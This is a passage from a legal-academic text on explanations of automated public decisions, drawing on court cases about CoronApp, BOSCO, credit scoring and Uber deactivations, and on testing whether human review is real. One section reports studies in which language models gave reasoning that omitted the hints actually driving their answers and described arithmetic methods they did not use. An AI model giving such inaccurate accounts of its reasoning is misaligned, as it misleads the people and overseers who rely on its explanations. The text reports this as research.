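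Under reasonableness review, the judge would look at the city's whole effort to inform people, including whether it has put anyone in charge of explaining the rankings and given them a budget, whether the leaflet reaches people who are homeless or don't read the official language, and whether the city offers anything to applicants in urgent need whose rank has suddenly dropped. The city would also have to disclose why it chose a leaflet and what else it considered. It would probably lose if it had never thought about any of this. It could then repair the policy with a helpline and a yearly review, but the woman might still not learn why she is 610th.

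A judge who used a minimum core would list what every applicant must get now. The list might include notice that software ranked her, the facts it held about her, the factors that most affected her score, and the name of someone who can correct mistakes. The leaflet plainly fails this test, so the city would have to send the woman a letter with this information. Under the UN committee's version, the city could argue that it lacks the resources, but that would be difficult if the program already stores her data and score. The judge would also have to show that the list was more than her own invention. She could borrow from legislation, such as the French rules that require public bodies to tell people which data and parameters an algorithm applied to them. The letter would explain how the formula had treated the woman, but not whether the formula makes sense.

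Under the German method, the judge would examine the ranking itself. The city would have to state what the ranking is for, show that its formula suits that aim, and give a source for each number. Suppose the city claims to put the neediest households first, but its program deducts 15 points from anyone who has moved more than twice in three years. People in bad housing move often, so the deduction seems to work against the city's own aim. If nobody can say where the 15 came from, the deduction has the same defect as the 80 per cent cut for vehicle parts. The city would have to justify it or drop it. The woman might rise in the ranking, but not if her fall had some other cause.

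With the leaflet alone, the city would probably fail all of these tests. The answers differ once it does a little more.

| What the city does | Reasonableness review | Minimum core | Check of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the leaflet and adopts a funded plan to write to applicants within two years, the most urgent cases first | Probably passes | Fails until the letters arrive | Fails |
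| Writes to every applicant with her data, her score and the main reasons, but has no source for the 15 points | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
| Publishes the whole calculation with evidence for each number, but writes to nobody | Uncertain | Fails | Passes |

The result in the last row is uncertain under reasonableness review because a technical report is of little use to someone living in a hostel. *Grootboom* suggests that a city can't ignore the people with the greatest need, even if its information serves everyone else well.

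A judge without technical training would find the minimum core easiest to apply, because she only has to compare the city's letter with a list. The hard part is writing the list. Reasonableness review is familiar to most judges, but it gives them little basis for questioning a confident official's description of a complicated system. The check of the calculation looks the most technical, but any judge can ask where a number came from. The German judges heard from the national statistics office and from welfare associations, but they needed no statistics to see that a government can't deduct the cost of gliders from people who may never have bought one.

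The question works best when a person chose the number. If the city had used machine learning, the program would have derived its own weights from past allocations, and no official could give a reason for each one. The judge could still ask which past decisions people chose to train it on, what result they chose to have it predict, and whether anyone tested it on families like this one. She would probably need an independent expert to evaluate the answers. For a formula written by officials, the most useful approach is probably to combine a short minimum core, which ensures that the claimant gets an answer, with a check of the calculation, which makes the answer worth having.

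### When the test is too weak or too rigid

A test is too weak if any plan passes. One warning sign is that the judgment describes the government's meetings, studies and revisions at length but hardly discusses what the claimant received. Another is that producing more documents always helps the defendant. A judge can check for this by asking the government's lawyers, early in the case, what facts would make the government lose. If they can't name any, the test is too weak. Reasonableness review can avoid this problem. In *Grootboom*, the court used it to identify a serious gap in a programme that had built more than a million houses. In *Mazibuko*, the court indicated that Johannesburg might have lost if it had never revised its policy.

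The test is too rigid if it requires the same disclosure for every system. Suppose the court in the housing case drew up a list of required documents, and other judges then applied it to a chatbot that answers questions about refuse collection. Its users need to know only that they are talking to a machine and how to reach a person, so sending them letters with individual reasons would waste public money. For a program that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, the same list would require too little, because someone whose payments have stopped also needs to know how often the program is wrong.

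A fixed list also goes out of date. The German Federal Constitutional Court required the legislature to keep reviewing the benefit and to react promptly when prices rose, and a list written for one generation of software would need similar updating. Courts can avoid much of this trouble by defining the minimum by what people must be able to do with the information. If they must learn enough to spot a mistake and contest the result, one sentence may be enough for the chatbot, while the fraud program requires much more. The agency that runs the fraud program will object that a full explanation would teach people how to cheat it.

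## Getting information about a system its owner wants kept secret

The owner of a program seldom denies that people have a right to information about it. Owners usually argue that disclosure would do damage by helping hackers get into the database or applicants cheat. Judges find this hard to assess because they know the software less well than the owner does. Colombia's Constitutional Court, Spain's Supreme Court and the EU's Court of Justice all ruled on such arguments in 2025, and none of them simply took the owner's word.

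### The source code of CoronApp

During the pandemic, Colombia's government ran CoronApp, a phone app that recorded users' locations, used Bluetooth to trace contact with infected people, and let users report their own and their family's symptoms. By December 2020 it had been downloaded about 13.5 million times and had 3.8 million active users. On 6 August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the Agencia Nacional Digital, the state agency that developed the app, for its source code (the instructions programmers write for a computer) and the record of changes to it. He did not ask for anyone's data.

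The agency refused in October and again in November. It argued that publication would endanger users' personal information, that the National Institute of Health held the copyright, and that the app was still changing, so there was no final version to publish. Upegui filed a tutela in December. Colombia's access law allows this after the agency has declined to reconsider, unless the refusal is based on national security, defence or foreign relations.

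He lost twice in under three months. The first judge thought it unclear whether publication would put users at risk, and concluded that such a technical matter called for the greatest caution. The appeal tribunal consulted its own computer staff, who reported that the code contained no personal data, but that publishing it might help someone find an unknown or unrepaired flaw and so "perhaps" reach such data. The tribunal considered that risk enough reason to keep the code secret.

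In *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), the Constitutional Court reversed both rulings and criticised the lower judges for letting their doubts count against Upegui. Under the access law, the body that refuses information has to prove its case, and any remaining doubt counts in favour of disclosure. This rule probably helped Upegui more than any technical finding, because a judge who can't evaluate software can still see whether an agency has proved its claims.

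### The harm test

A Colombian body that withholds information must pass what lawyers there call the harm test, which requires it to show four things:

1. Secrecy serves an aim that the constitution or a statute recognises.
2. The information falls under an exception listed in the access law.
3. Disclosure would cause harm that is present, probable and specific.
4. The harm would outweigh the public's interest in the information.

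The agency had given three grounds, and the court took each of them as far as it would go.

| Ground | Legitimate aim | Listed exception | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Yes | Yes, under privacy, although the agency never cited it | Not proved |
| Public health | Yes | No, because no law expressly made the code secret | Not examined |
| Copyright | Yes | No, because the list covers trade secrets but not copyright | Not examined |

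Colombia's access-to-information law lets officials withhold information on public health grounds only if another rule already forbids its release. Such a rule exists for intelligence files but not for the code of a health app.

The copyright objection failed because an author can publish a work and keep the copyright, whereas a trade secret loses its value once competitors know it. The copyright also belonged to a public body. The agency had built the Android version from other people's open-source software, under a licence that requires anyone who passes on a modified version to share its code. The agency argued that less than 6 per cent of the original code remained, but the court held that the modifications had to be accessible too.

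The remaining issue was personal data. The agency had already violated Upegui's right by failing to identify a legal exception, but the court addressed the issue because it had never done so before. A regulation defines the kinds of harm that count. Present harm is neither remote nor merely possible, probable harm requires circumstances that could actually bring it about, and specific harm is more definite than a general danger.

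The court found that the agency had shown none of these. Users' details should be stored in separate databases with their own encryption and passwords, and officials can remove any access keys from the code before releasing it. A fraudster could build a fake CoronApp to trick people without the code, as the tribunal's expert had also pointed out. The agency itself told the Constitutional Court in 2022 that developers could keep the data safe even if the code was public. It never explained what circumstances would lead to an attack, and it referred only to unidentified people who might do unspecified things.

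Experience in other countries supported the court. An EU study of 27 national contact-tracing apps found that 25 were open source, and the World Health Organization had recommended publishing the code. When such apps exposed personal data, the cause was human error or poor security design, not publication of the code. The court added that publication can improve security, because outsiders find flaws and suggest fixes.

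The agency also failed at the last stage, because it had never weighed the harm against the public interest, considered anything milder than a refusal, or set a time limit. It promised to publish the final version, but everyone who advised the court on the point agreed that an app like this has no final version.

This test may demand too much on security. An agency that knows of a specific flaw can hardly describe it in a public letter, and it can't describe a flaw that it hasn't found. CoronApp's developers had admitted that the current version had vulnerabilities. The court answered that officials have a duty to protect the data and build secure software, whether or not they publish the code. That is fair for a phone app under constant development, but less convincing for a twenty-year-old benefits system that nobody has the budget to rebuild. It would be better there for the agency to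 show the judge the flaw in private and keep the code secret for a fixed period while engineers repair it.

### Less than the whole code

The court did not hold that every program the state uses is open to the public. It accepted that full publication could sometimes endanger national security or reveal business secrets, and that a meaningful explanation might then serve people better. But an agency that proves harm still can't simply refuse. Officials and judges must look for the form of disclosure that reveals the most without disproportionate damage to other interests. The court mentioned several:

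- The agency removes the risky passages and releases the rest.
- The requester receives the code after signing a promise not to use it commercially, and may have to report any plan to share it.
- The agency writes an explanation or report on how the system works.
- An outside auditor examines the system.

Most of these arrangements already existed abroad. France's access commission had allowed an agency to delete the parts of a program that might reveal commercial secrets. Italy had given people access to software on condition that they did not reproduce it for profit. In Canada, a vendor's program may stay secret, but the government keeps the power to inspect and audit it and must still give the public a meaningful explanation.

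Upegui won four and a half years after his request. By then the health ministry had long since replaced CoronApp, so nobody could use the code to correct the app while people depended on it. The ruling may matter more for other systems. A 2023 study had counted at least 111 automated decision systems that Colombian public bodies were piloting or using. The court therefore added measures to make the state publish more about its algorithms, which led to general transparency standards.

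### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households 35 per cent off the energy charge on their electricity bills, and severely vulnerable households 50 per cent. A household applies to its electricity company, which checks whether the applicant qualifies using BOSCO, a government program connected to tax and social security records. In 2018, Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies through journalism and legal action, asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical documents and source code.

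| Date | Who decided | Result for the source code |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Transparency Council | Refused, but the ministry had to release the technical specification and test results |
| December 2021 | Central administrative court | Refused |
| April 2024 | Audiencia Nacional, the appeal court | Refused |
| September 2025 | Tribunal Supremo, the Supreme Court | Granted |

In 2019, the year of the council's decision, Civio reported significant errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It then spent six more years in dispute over the code, which it wanted to check for other errors.

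The lower courts relied heavily on a report from the official whose department ran BOSCO. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), he warned that an attacker could study the code for an unknown flaw. The attacker might then reach records of applicants' income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, and the ministry's staff would probably not notice. The appeal court found his report conclusive and remarked that Civio could have brought its own expert. It also held that a public body can own intellectual property in software and rely on it to refuse access.

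The Spanish appeal court and the Colombian court heard similar warnings but reached opposite results, largely because they placed the burden of proof on different sides. In Spain, Civio had to disprove the danger of a program it had never seen, while the Colombian agency had to prove the danger and could not.

The government's lawyers also argued that BOSCO was only a tool and that anyone could read the conditions for the discount in the legislation. They said applicants who thought a refusal was wrong could prove that they met those conditions, without having to show that the program had made a mistake. That is true for people who contest a refusal, but others may well assume that an official system is right and that they don't qualify. A program that applies the law incorrectly will also keep refusing other people in the same position.

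Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code. The country's transparency law allows limits on access to protect intellectual property and public security, among other reasons, but any limit must be justified, be proportionate, and take account of any overriding interest in disclosure. The court weighed these interests and ruled for Civio. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, neither security nor intellectual property now automatically justifies secrecy. The court also described access to public information as a constitutional right that a person can enforce against the administration, which makes it harder for officials to treat disclosure as a favour.

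The ruling concerned only one program, and the exceptions remain in the statute, so a ministry with stronger evidence of danger could still win. BOSCO also applies fixed rules that are already public. As a fallback, Civio asked for at least the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the conditions in the law were there. That check works only when a program has written rules to compare with the law. The transparency law also covers material that public bodies acquire from others, but a private supplier would have a stronger intellectual property claim than a ministry that owns its program.

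Civio may still have to press for the source code. The case documents it has put online include the functional analysis and use cases that the ministry released after the council's decision, but not the code, and Civio says the ruling makes it possible to check for further errors.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Access requests like Upegui's or Civio's work against public bodies, but in Austria a customer called CK in the court papers needed information from a private company. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract at 10 euros a month based on an automated check of her ability to pay by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The company argued that this was a trade secret and lost in 2019.

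The company had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. After losing in court, it sent her nothing further, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had done enough. The information she did have was also suspicious, because it showed her credit standing as very good, which does not explain why she was refused a phone contract for 10 euros.

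She went back to court, and the judge in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company had to tell her. The expert asked for the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The judge then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

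In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. This settles the uncertainty that Edwards and Veale described in 2018 over which of the two the GDPR requires. The court drew support from recital 71 and reasoned that people can't use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

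An adequate explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. The company can't refuse on the grounds that the system is complicated. It also can't just send her the formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference between the good rating it reported to her and the bad one that apparently lost her the contract.

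The court held that if a firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a country can't fix in advance the result of an assessment that judges have to make case by case.

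Under this procedure, the judge may see a formula that CK and her lawyer can't, and she would have to trust the judge to find the mistakes in it. The Vienna court had asked what rights she would have then, and was told only that a judge may authorise full or partial disclosure. EU rules on lawsuits over stolen trade secrets offer a possible model. They let a court restrict who sees the secret material, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must have access. Those rules don't govern a request like CK's, but a national judge could adopt a similar arrangement and require the people who see the formula to keep it confidential.

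The right also covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. CK benefited from the court's earlier ruling on SCHUFA, which applied that article to credit scores like hers. Someone whose case a human official seriously reconsidered would need to rely on another provision, perhaps Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Code, explanation or audit

Claimants often ask for source code because it sounds like the most complete answer. What it reveals depends on the kind of system.

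| Form of disclosure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether officials translated the law correctly into a program | Few people can read it, and it says little about a machine-learned model |
| Explanation to the person | Which of her data counted, and what would have changed the result | The owner writes it, and she may have no way to check it |
| Independent audit | How often the system is wrong, and for which groups | The public has to trust the auditor, and one claimant may need an answer sooner |

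If officials wrote the rules for the imaginary housing program that ranked a woman 610th, its source code would contain the 15-point deduction for people who move often. A programmer, a housing charity or a journalist could find it in an afternoon. Publishing the code would therefore help every applicant, including those who never complain. But the woman would still need someone to tell her which line affected her.

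For a program that uses machine learning, the source code would be much less useful. Programmers write the code that learns from past allocations and the code that runs the finished model, but not the weights that decide the ranking. She could win an order like Civio's, receive all the source code, and still not know why she is 610th. She would do better to ask for the training data, the chosen outcome and the test results, which a judge checking the calculation would also want. In *Sentencia T-067/25*, the court listed most of this among the information that can make a system transparent, along with who designed the system and how far people intervene in its operation.

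The explanation the Court of Justice suggested works for both kinds of system. The city can change one fact about the woman, run the program again and see whether her place moves, without understanding the weights. But many different changes might each move her place. The city could tell her that she would rank higher with a third child, and not mention that she would also rank higher in a different postcode. The postcode may be the fact she could use to challenge the decision, since it suggests that the program penalises a neighbourhood. A court could prevent this by requiring the city to test every item of data it holds about her.

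A large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, can write a fluent explanation of why it scored an application as it did, but experiments suggest that an organisation shouldn't paste that explanation into the letter. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for the answer.

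*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler case, tracing how a Claude model added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the result, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

A paragraph of this kind could pass for a meaningful explanation because it is easy to follow. But the EU court asked for the procedure that the organisation actually applied, and a plausible explanation isn't evidence of that. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments. An organisation that believes its newer model gives accurate reasons can reasonably be asked to prove it, for example with a test like the one with the hints.

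An independent audit avoids some of these difficulties. The auditor can run thousands of cases through the program, compare the results for different groups, and examine secret material without publishing it. Audits work particularly well for systems that use machine learning or come from private suppliers. Similarly, the EU's AI Act keeps source code confidential but lets a supervisory authority see it in certain cases. With an audit, though, everyone else has to rely on the auditor's competence and independence, and the body that pays for the audit may also write its terms. A court can reduce this problem by appointing the expert itself, as the judge in Vienna did, and by letting the claimant propose questions.

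These forms work better together. Every person should get the explanation, because it costs least and is the only form addressed to them. If a public program has fixed rules, the state should normally disclose the source code too, since it has no competitors to protect the code from and the rules are supposed to be the law anyway. If the weights are machine-learned or the program belongs to a supplier, a judge would usually learn more from an audit than from the code. Legal systems already differ on the default. France has treated source code as an administrative document since 2016, and its government has published the code that calculates taxes. In Spain, a foundation needed seven years to win access to the code of one program.

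### If people learn to cheat

The remaining objection is that people who know how a system works will change their behaviour to get the result they want, which specialists call gaming. In *Sentencia T-067/25*, the court accepted that the risk is real but thought it should not be a worry if the system is robust enough. Designers can foresee weak points and allow for them from the start. Knowing the criteria may also lead people to do what the system is meant to encourage. The court's example was a credit program that gives a higher score to people who pay their taxes on time. If that became known, some people would start paying on time, and nobody would be worse off.

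The court relied partly on *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), in which Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game a system in far fewer situations than officials tend to claim. Often people can't change the facts the system uses, or can change them only by actually becoming better candidates. For example, reading the source code doesn't change whether an applicant for BOSCO's discount has a disability certificate or a large family.

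The credit example is easy, though, because paying taxes on time is the behaviour the lender wants. A program used to detect benefit fraud may rely on signs that have no value in themselves, such as several claims from the same computer or a bank account opened the day before. Once fraudsters know the signs, they can easily switch to different computers and older accounts, and the program stops working. Honest claimants gain nothing from the change. The agency therefore has a good reason to keep part of the system secret, and the harm test allows this if the agency can show which sign people would avoid and how.

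The reason for secrecy covers only those signs. The agency can still publish the legal conditions for the benefit, the kinds of records it checks, and how often the program flags someone who turns out to be innocent. An auditor can examine the secret signs and report whether they affect some groups more than others, such as families who share one computer in a hostel.

A claimant whose payments have stopped needs more information than the public does, because she can't show that the agency is wrong without knowing which fact counted against her. She already knows that the program flagged her, so telling her that four claims came from one computer reveals much less than publishing the whole list of warning signs would. If the agency thinks even this reveals too much, it can show the information to a judge and argue for keeping it secret.

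## Checking whether human oversight is real

When someone challenges an automated decision, the organisation often answers that a member of staff checked it. In the EU, this answer can take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions, and may also free the organisation from the duty to explain the system's logic. Firms therefore have a reason to put an employee at the end of the process even if she approves everything. Courts have had to decide when an employee's involvement means that a decision is no longer fully automated.

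### The score that settled the loan

The credit agency SCHUFA relied on a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in 2023. It said that it only supplied a score and that its customers decided whom to lend to. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was poor. The CJEU held that a score with that much influence is itself the decision, even if the lender's staff make the final choice. Otherwise firms could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between two companies.

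They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a firm needs a legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent, before it makes fully automated decisions.

Under this approach, the influence of the output matters more than the presence of a person. But the judges took the finding about banks from the German court, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) observes. They also didn't specify how closely a lender must follow a score before it draws "strongly" on it. Measuring how often the lender follows the score wouldn't be enough to settle the matter, because careful and careless loan officers will both agree nearly every time with a score that is usually right.

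### Four Uber drivers

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its software only raises a signal, and that a specialised team then investigates and two employees must agree. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The drivers had not disputed Uber's description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

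Uber told the Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but the judges saw no evidence that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before making a final decision. Three of the drivers won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed him or her in person before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had intervened, according to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati.

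An interview is reasonable evidence of human oversight, since the employee at least hears information the software didn't have. But it isn't conclusive, because the employee can listen and then confirm the fraud signal regardless. The case involved only four drivers, too few to show whether interviews ever changed the result.

On the same day the court decided two related cases, against Uber and its rival Ola, about software that matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the risk of fraud. It granted most of the drivers' requests for information, but ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to learn the logic of a system only if the decision was fully automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises that reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.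 Under the Dutch reading, a claimant must show that the human review was a sham before she can get the information that would help her show it.

Uber also withheld information that the drivers had won the right to see. The Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it withheld the information, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

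A regulator can look at far more cases than a judge. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using software to deactivate drivers without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. The authority had investigated Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022 after 171 French drivers complained, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The fine is the second largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). Uber is appealing.

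### Teachers in Italy, a judge in Colombia

Italian courts took up the question after an algorithm assigned teachers to posts under a school reform's 2015 recruitment plan. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026) describes how judges disagreed. The regional administrative court of Lazio held that an algorithm could never offer the protections of fair procedure. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, decided in April 2019 that officials may automate standardised procedures that rely on verifiable data and leave no room for discretion. In December 2019 it added that people must be able to learn how the algorithm works, that the algorithm must not discriminate, and that officials may not leave the decision to software alone. An official must be able to check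 the result and confirm or reject it.

On this view, officials do much of the human work in advance by choosing, testing and updating the algorithm. A judge must be able to examine every part of it afterwards. The Council of State accepted that the judge may be the first person to assess a case. That is realistic for a procedure with tens of thousands of applicants, but only people who sue are sure to get a human assessment.

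In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge copied answers from ChatGPT 3.5 into a judgment. A mother in Cartagena had filed a tutela against her young autistic son's health insurer over fees and the cost of travelling to his therapy, and the judge ruled for the boy. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional held that the judgment was valid because a person had still decided the case. The judge had identified the rules and the precedent and reached a conclusion before using ChatGPT.

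The court nevertheless found that the judge had not fully met the duties of transparency and responsibility. A judge who uses such a tool must tell the parties, explain how it works and what its limits are, show what part its output played in the decision, and check that the information is true. Judges may ask a general-purpose chatbot for facts, such as what autism is, but may not ask it how to resolve a case. The court ordered the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidance within four months.

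Asking who decided first is a sensible test that anyone can understand, but the court had thin evidence for its answer. It relied on the judge's own statement and on the order of the paragraphs in the judgment, which an author can arrange in any order. A timestamped record of the questions would have been better. The test also doesn't suit a benefits office, where the software normally goes first. An office could adapt it by hiding the output in some cases until the caseworker has recorded her own view.

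### What to ask the organisation to prove

From these cases a judge can draw five elements to test.

| Element | Evidence of real oversight | Sign of a mere signature |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers may depart from the output, and some have done so | They need a manager's approval to disagree but not to agree |
| Access to the grounds | They see the file, the reasons for the output and the person's own account | They see a score or a fraud flag |
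| Time | The caseload allows them to read the file | The system logs approvals seconds apart |
| Training | They know the system's usual mistakes and could decide the case without it | They have learned only which buttons to press |
| Records | They note their reasons whether or not they agree | Every file contains the same sentence |

The European data protection authorities' guidelines, which Metikoš cites, already require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Italian rulings support giving reviewers access to the grounds for a result, since an official can't reject a result she doesn't understand, and T-323 supports training them. Uber lost largely because it lacked records. None of the four courts set a minimum time per case, so a judge has to infer one from the other requirements. Time is usually the easiest requirement to check, though, because the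 employer knows how many cases it assigns and how many people it pays.

An organisation could meet all five and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors. Whether people can do this work at all is a question of fact that researchers have studied for years.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, is the best-known survey of the rules, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they called for people to oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggested they couldn't do reliably. He drew on studies of an older generation of risk scores and decision aids. Later studies have tested people with newer tools, sometimes in their real jobs.

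*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some worked with a system that discriminated and others with one programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and in interviews afterwards participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

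Small changes to a review task can affect how carefully people check. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check labels suggested by an AI system, under randomly varied conditions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. The task was far simpler than judging a benefit claim, but in many offices it also takes more work to reject a system's suggestion than to accept it. If a caseworker can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to overturn it, a judge should expect her to confirm too many refusals.

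A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. Researchers randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation when deciding on bail in about 1,900 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. However, this judge was deciding cases with some advice, which is different from approving refusals a system has already produced.

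Reviewers' skills may also fade once they work with AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the software did cause it, a three-year-old training certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer can still decide a case unaided.

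None of this shows that oversight always fails. The results depend so much on the task, the tool and the office that a judge can't safely rely on a figure from a published study. She needs to find out how well the reviewers in the dispute before her do on the decisions they check.

### Ten thousand refusals a month

A benefits agency's software might refuse 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them wrongly. (South Africa's system for relief grants screens millions of applicants a month.) If five reviewers checked every refusal over 20 working days, each would have 100 cases a day, or 4.8 minutes per case in an eight-hour day without breaks. The agency might tell the court that its reviewers overturn 2 per cent of refusals, and that this proves they think for themselves.

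A 2 per cent overturn rate does not prove that human oversight is real, because reviewers who overturned 2 per cent of refusals at random would produce the same figure. If there were 10,000 refusals and one in 20 was wrong, these reviewers would reverse 200, of which about 10 would be real errors and 190 would be sound refusals.

Now suppose good reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors and reverse 1 per cent of the sound refusals. They correct 300 errors and wrongly reverse 95 sound refusals. Their override rate is 3.95 per cent, which looks only slightly different, and a careless team could have exactly the same rate.

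| Reviewers | Refusals overturned | Errors corrected | Sound refusals reversed | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent at random | 200 | 10 | 190 | 490 |
| Catch 60 per cent of errors | 395 | 300 | 95 | 200 |
| 3.95 per cent at random | 395 | about 20 | about 375 | about 480 |

A low rate needn't mean carelessness either. If the software made only 50 mistakes a month, perfect reviewers would overturn just 0.5 per cent.

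To tell these teams apart, the court needs an independent auditor to decide a sample of the cases again, with enough time and without seeing what the software or the reviewers concluded. The sample should include both refusals that the reviewers overturned and refusals that they upheld. Among 100 overturned refusals, the auditor would find about 76 that were wrong if the reviewers were good, and about five if they were guessing. Among 500 upheld refusals, she would find about 10 that were wrong if the reviewers were good, and about 25 if they were guessing. Scaling up the good team's results gives roughly 300 errors corrected and 200 missed, so the court can estimate that those reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors. At half an hour a case, the audit takes 300 hours.

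A sample of 400 from all 10,000 refusals would be simpler but much less useful. It would contain only about 20 errors, too few to reliably distinguish reviewers who catch 40 per cent of errors from those who catch 80 per cent.

The method works where a case has a right answer, as when the law defines who qualifies, but it works less well for predictions. Nobody knows whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, so an auditor can check only whether the facts were correct and the reasons made sense. Even after a good audit, the court must decide what is good enough, because the better team still leaves 200 people a month without money the law entitles them to.

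### Does oversight make bad systems respectable?

Green's second objection was that a promise of human oversight can legitimise a system the government shouldn't use at all, a problem that better reviewers would not fully solve. Legislators who worry about a fraud program may add a reviewer, feel reassured and approve it. When the program goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. Italy's 2025 law on AI makes the official who uses such a tool solely responsible for the resulting decision. That prevents agencies from blaming the computer, but a caseworker with 4.8 minutes per file would be responsible for decisions made with software she didn't choose and can't properly check.

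Defenders of the right can reply that taking it away wouldn't remove the software. In the example, 300 people a month would lose the reviewers who now rescue them. This is a good reply if the agency would run the program anyway, but not if the legislature agreed to the program because of the reviewers.

A better reply is that enforcing the right properly produces evidence against the system. The audit that measures the reviewers also shows that 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong and that some claimants are harmed more than others. A claimant could use that to argue that the agency should repair or abandon the program. This depends on the judge not accepting proof that a competent person reviewed the file as an answer to a complaint that the software is inaccurate or treats disabled claimants worse.

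Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm, and show that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. Judges usually get involved only after adoption, but they can refuse to give credit for oversight that nobody has tested. That would remove much of the comfort that a nominal reviewer provides.

### When no person stands between the steps

All the cases so far involve a single output that a person can accept or reject. An AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself, may not produce such an output. Suppose an agent handling a benefit claim requests the applicant's tax records but uses those of someone else with the same name. It emails her to explain income she never had, gets no reply because the address is old, and closes the claim as withdrawn. The reviewers check only refusals, so they never see this claim.

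Errors also accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 82 per cent of files without a mistake. Someone who reads the final letter may find nothing odd about the other 18 per cent.

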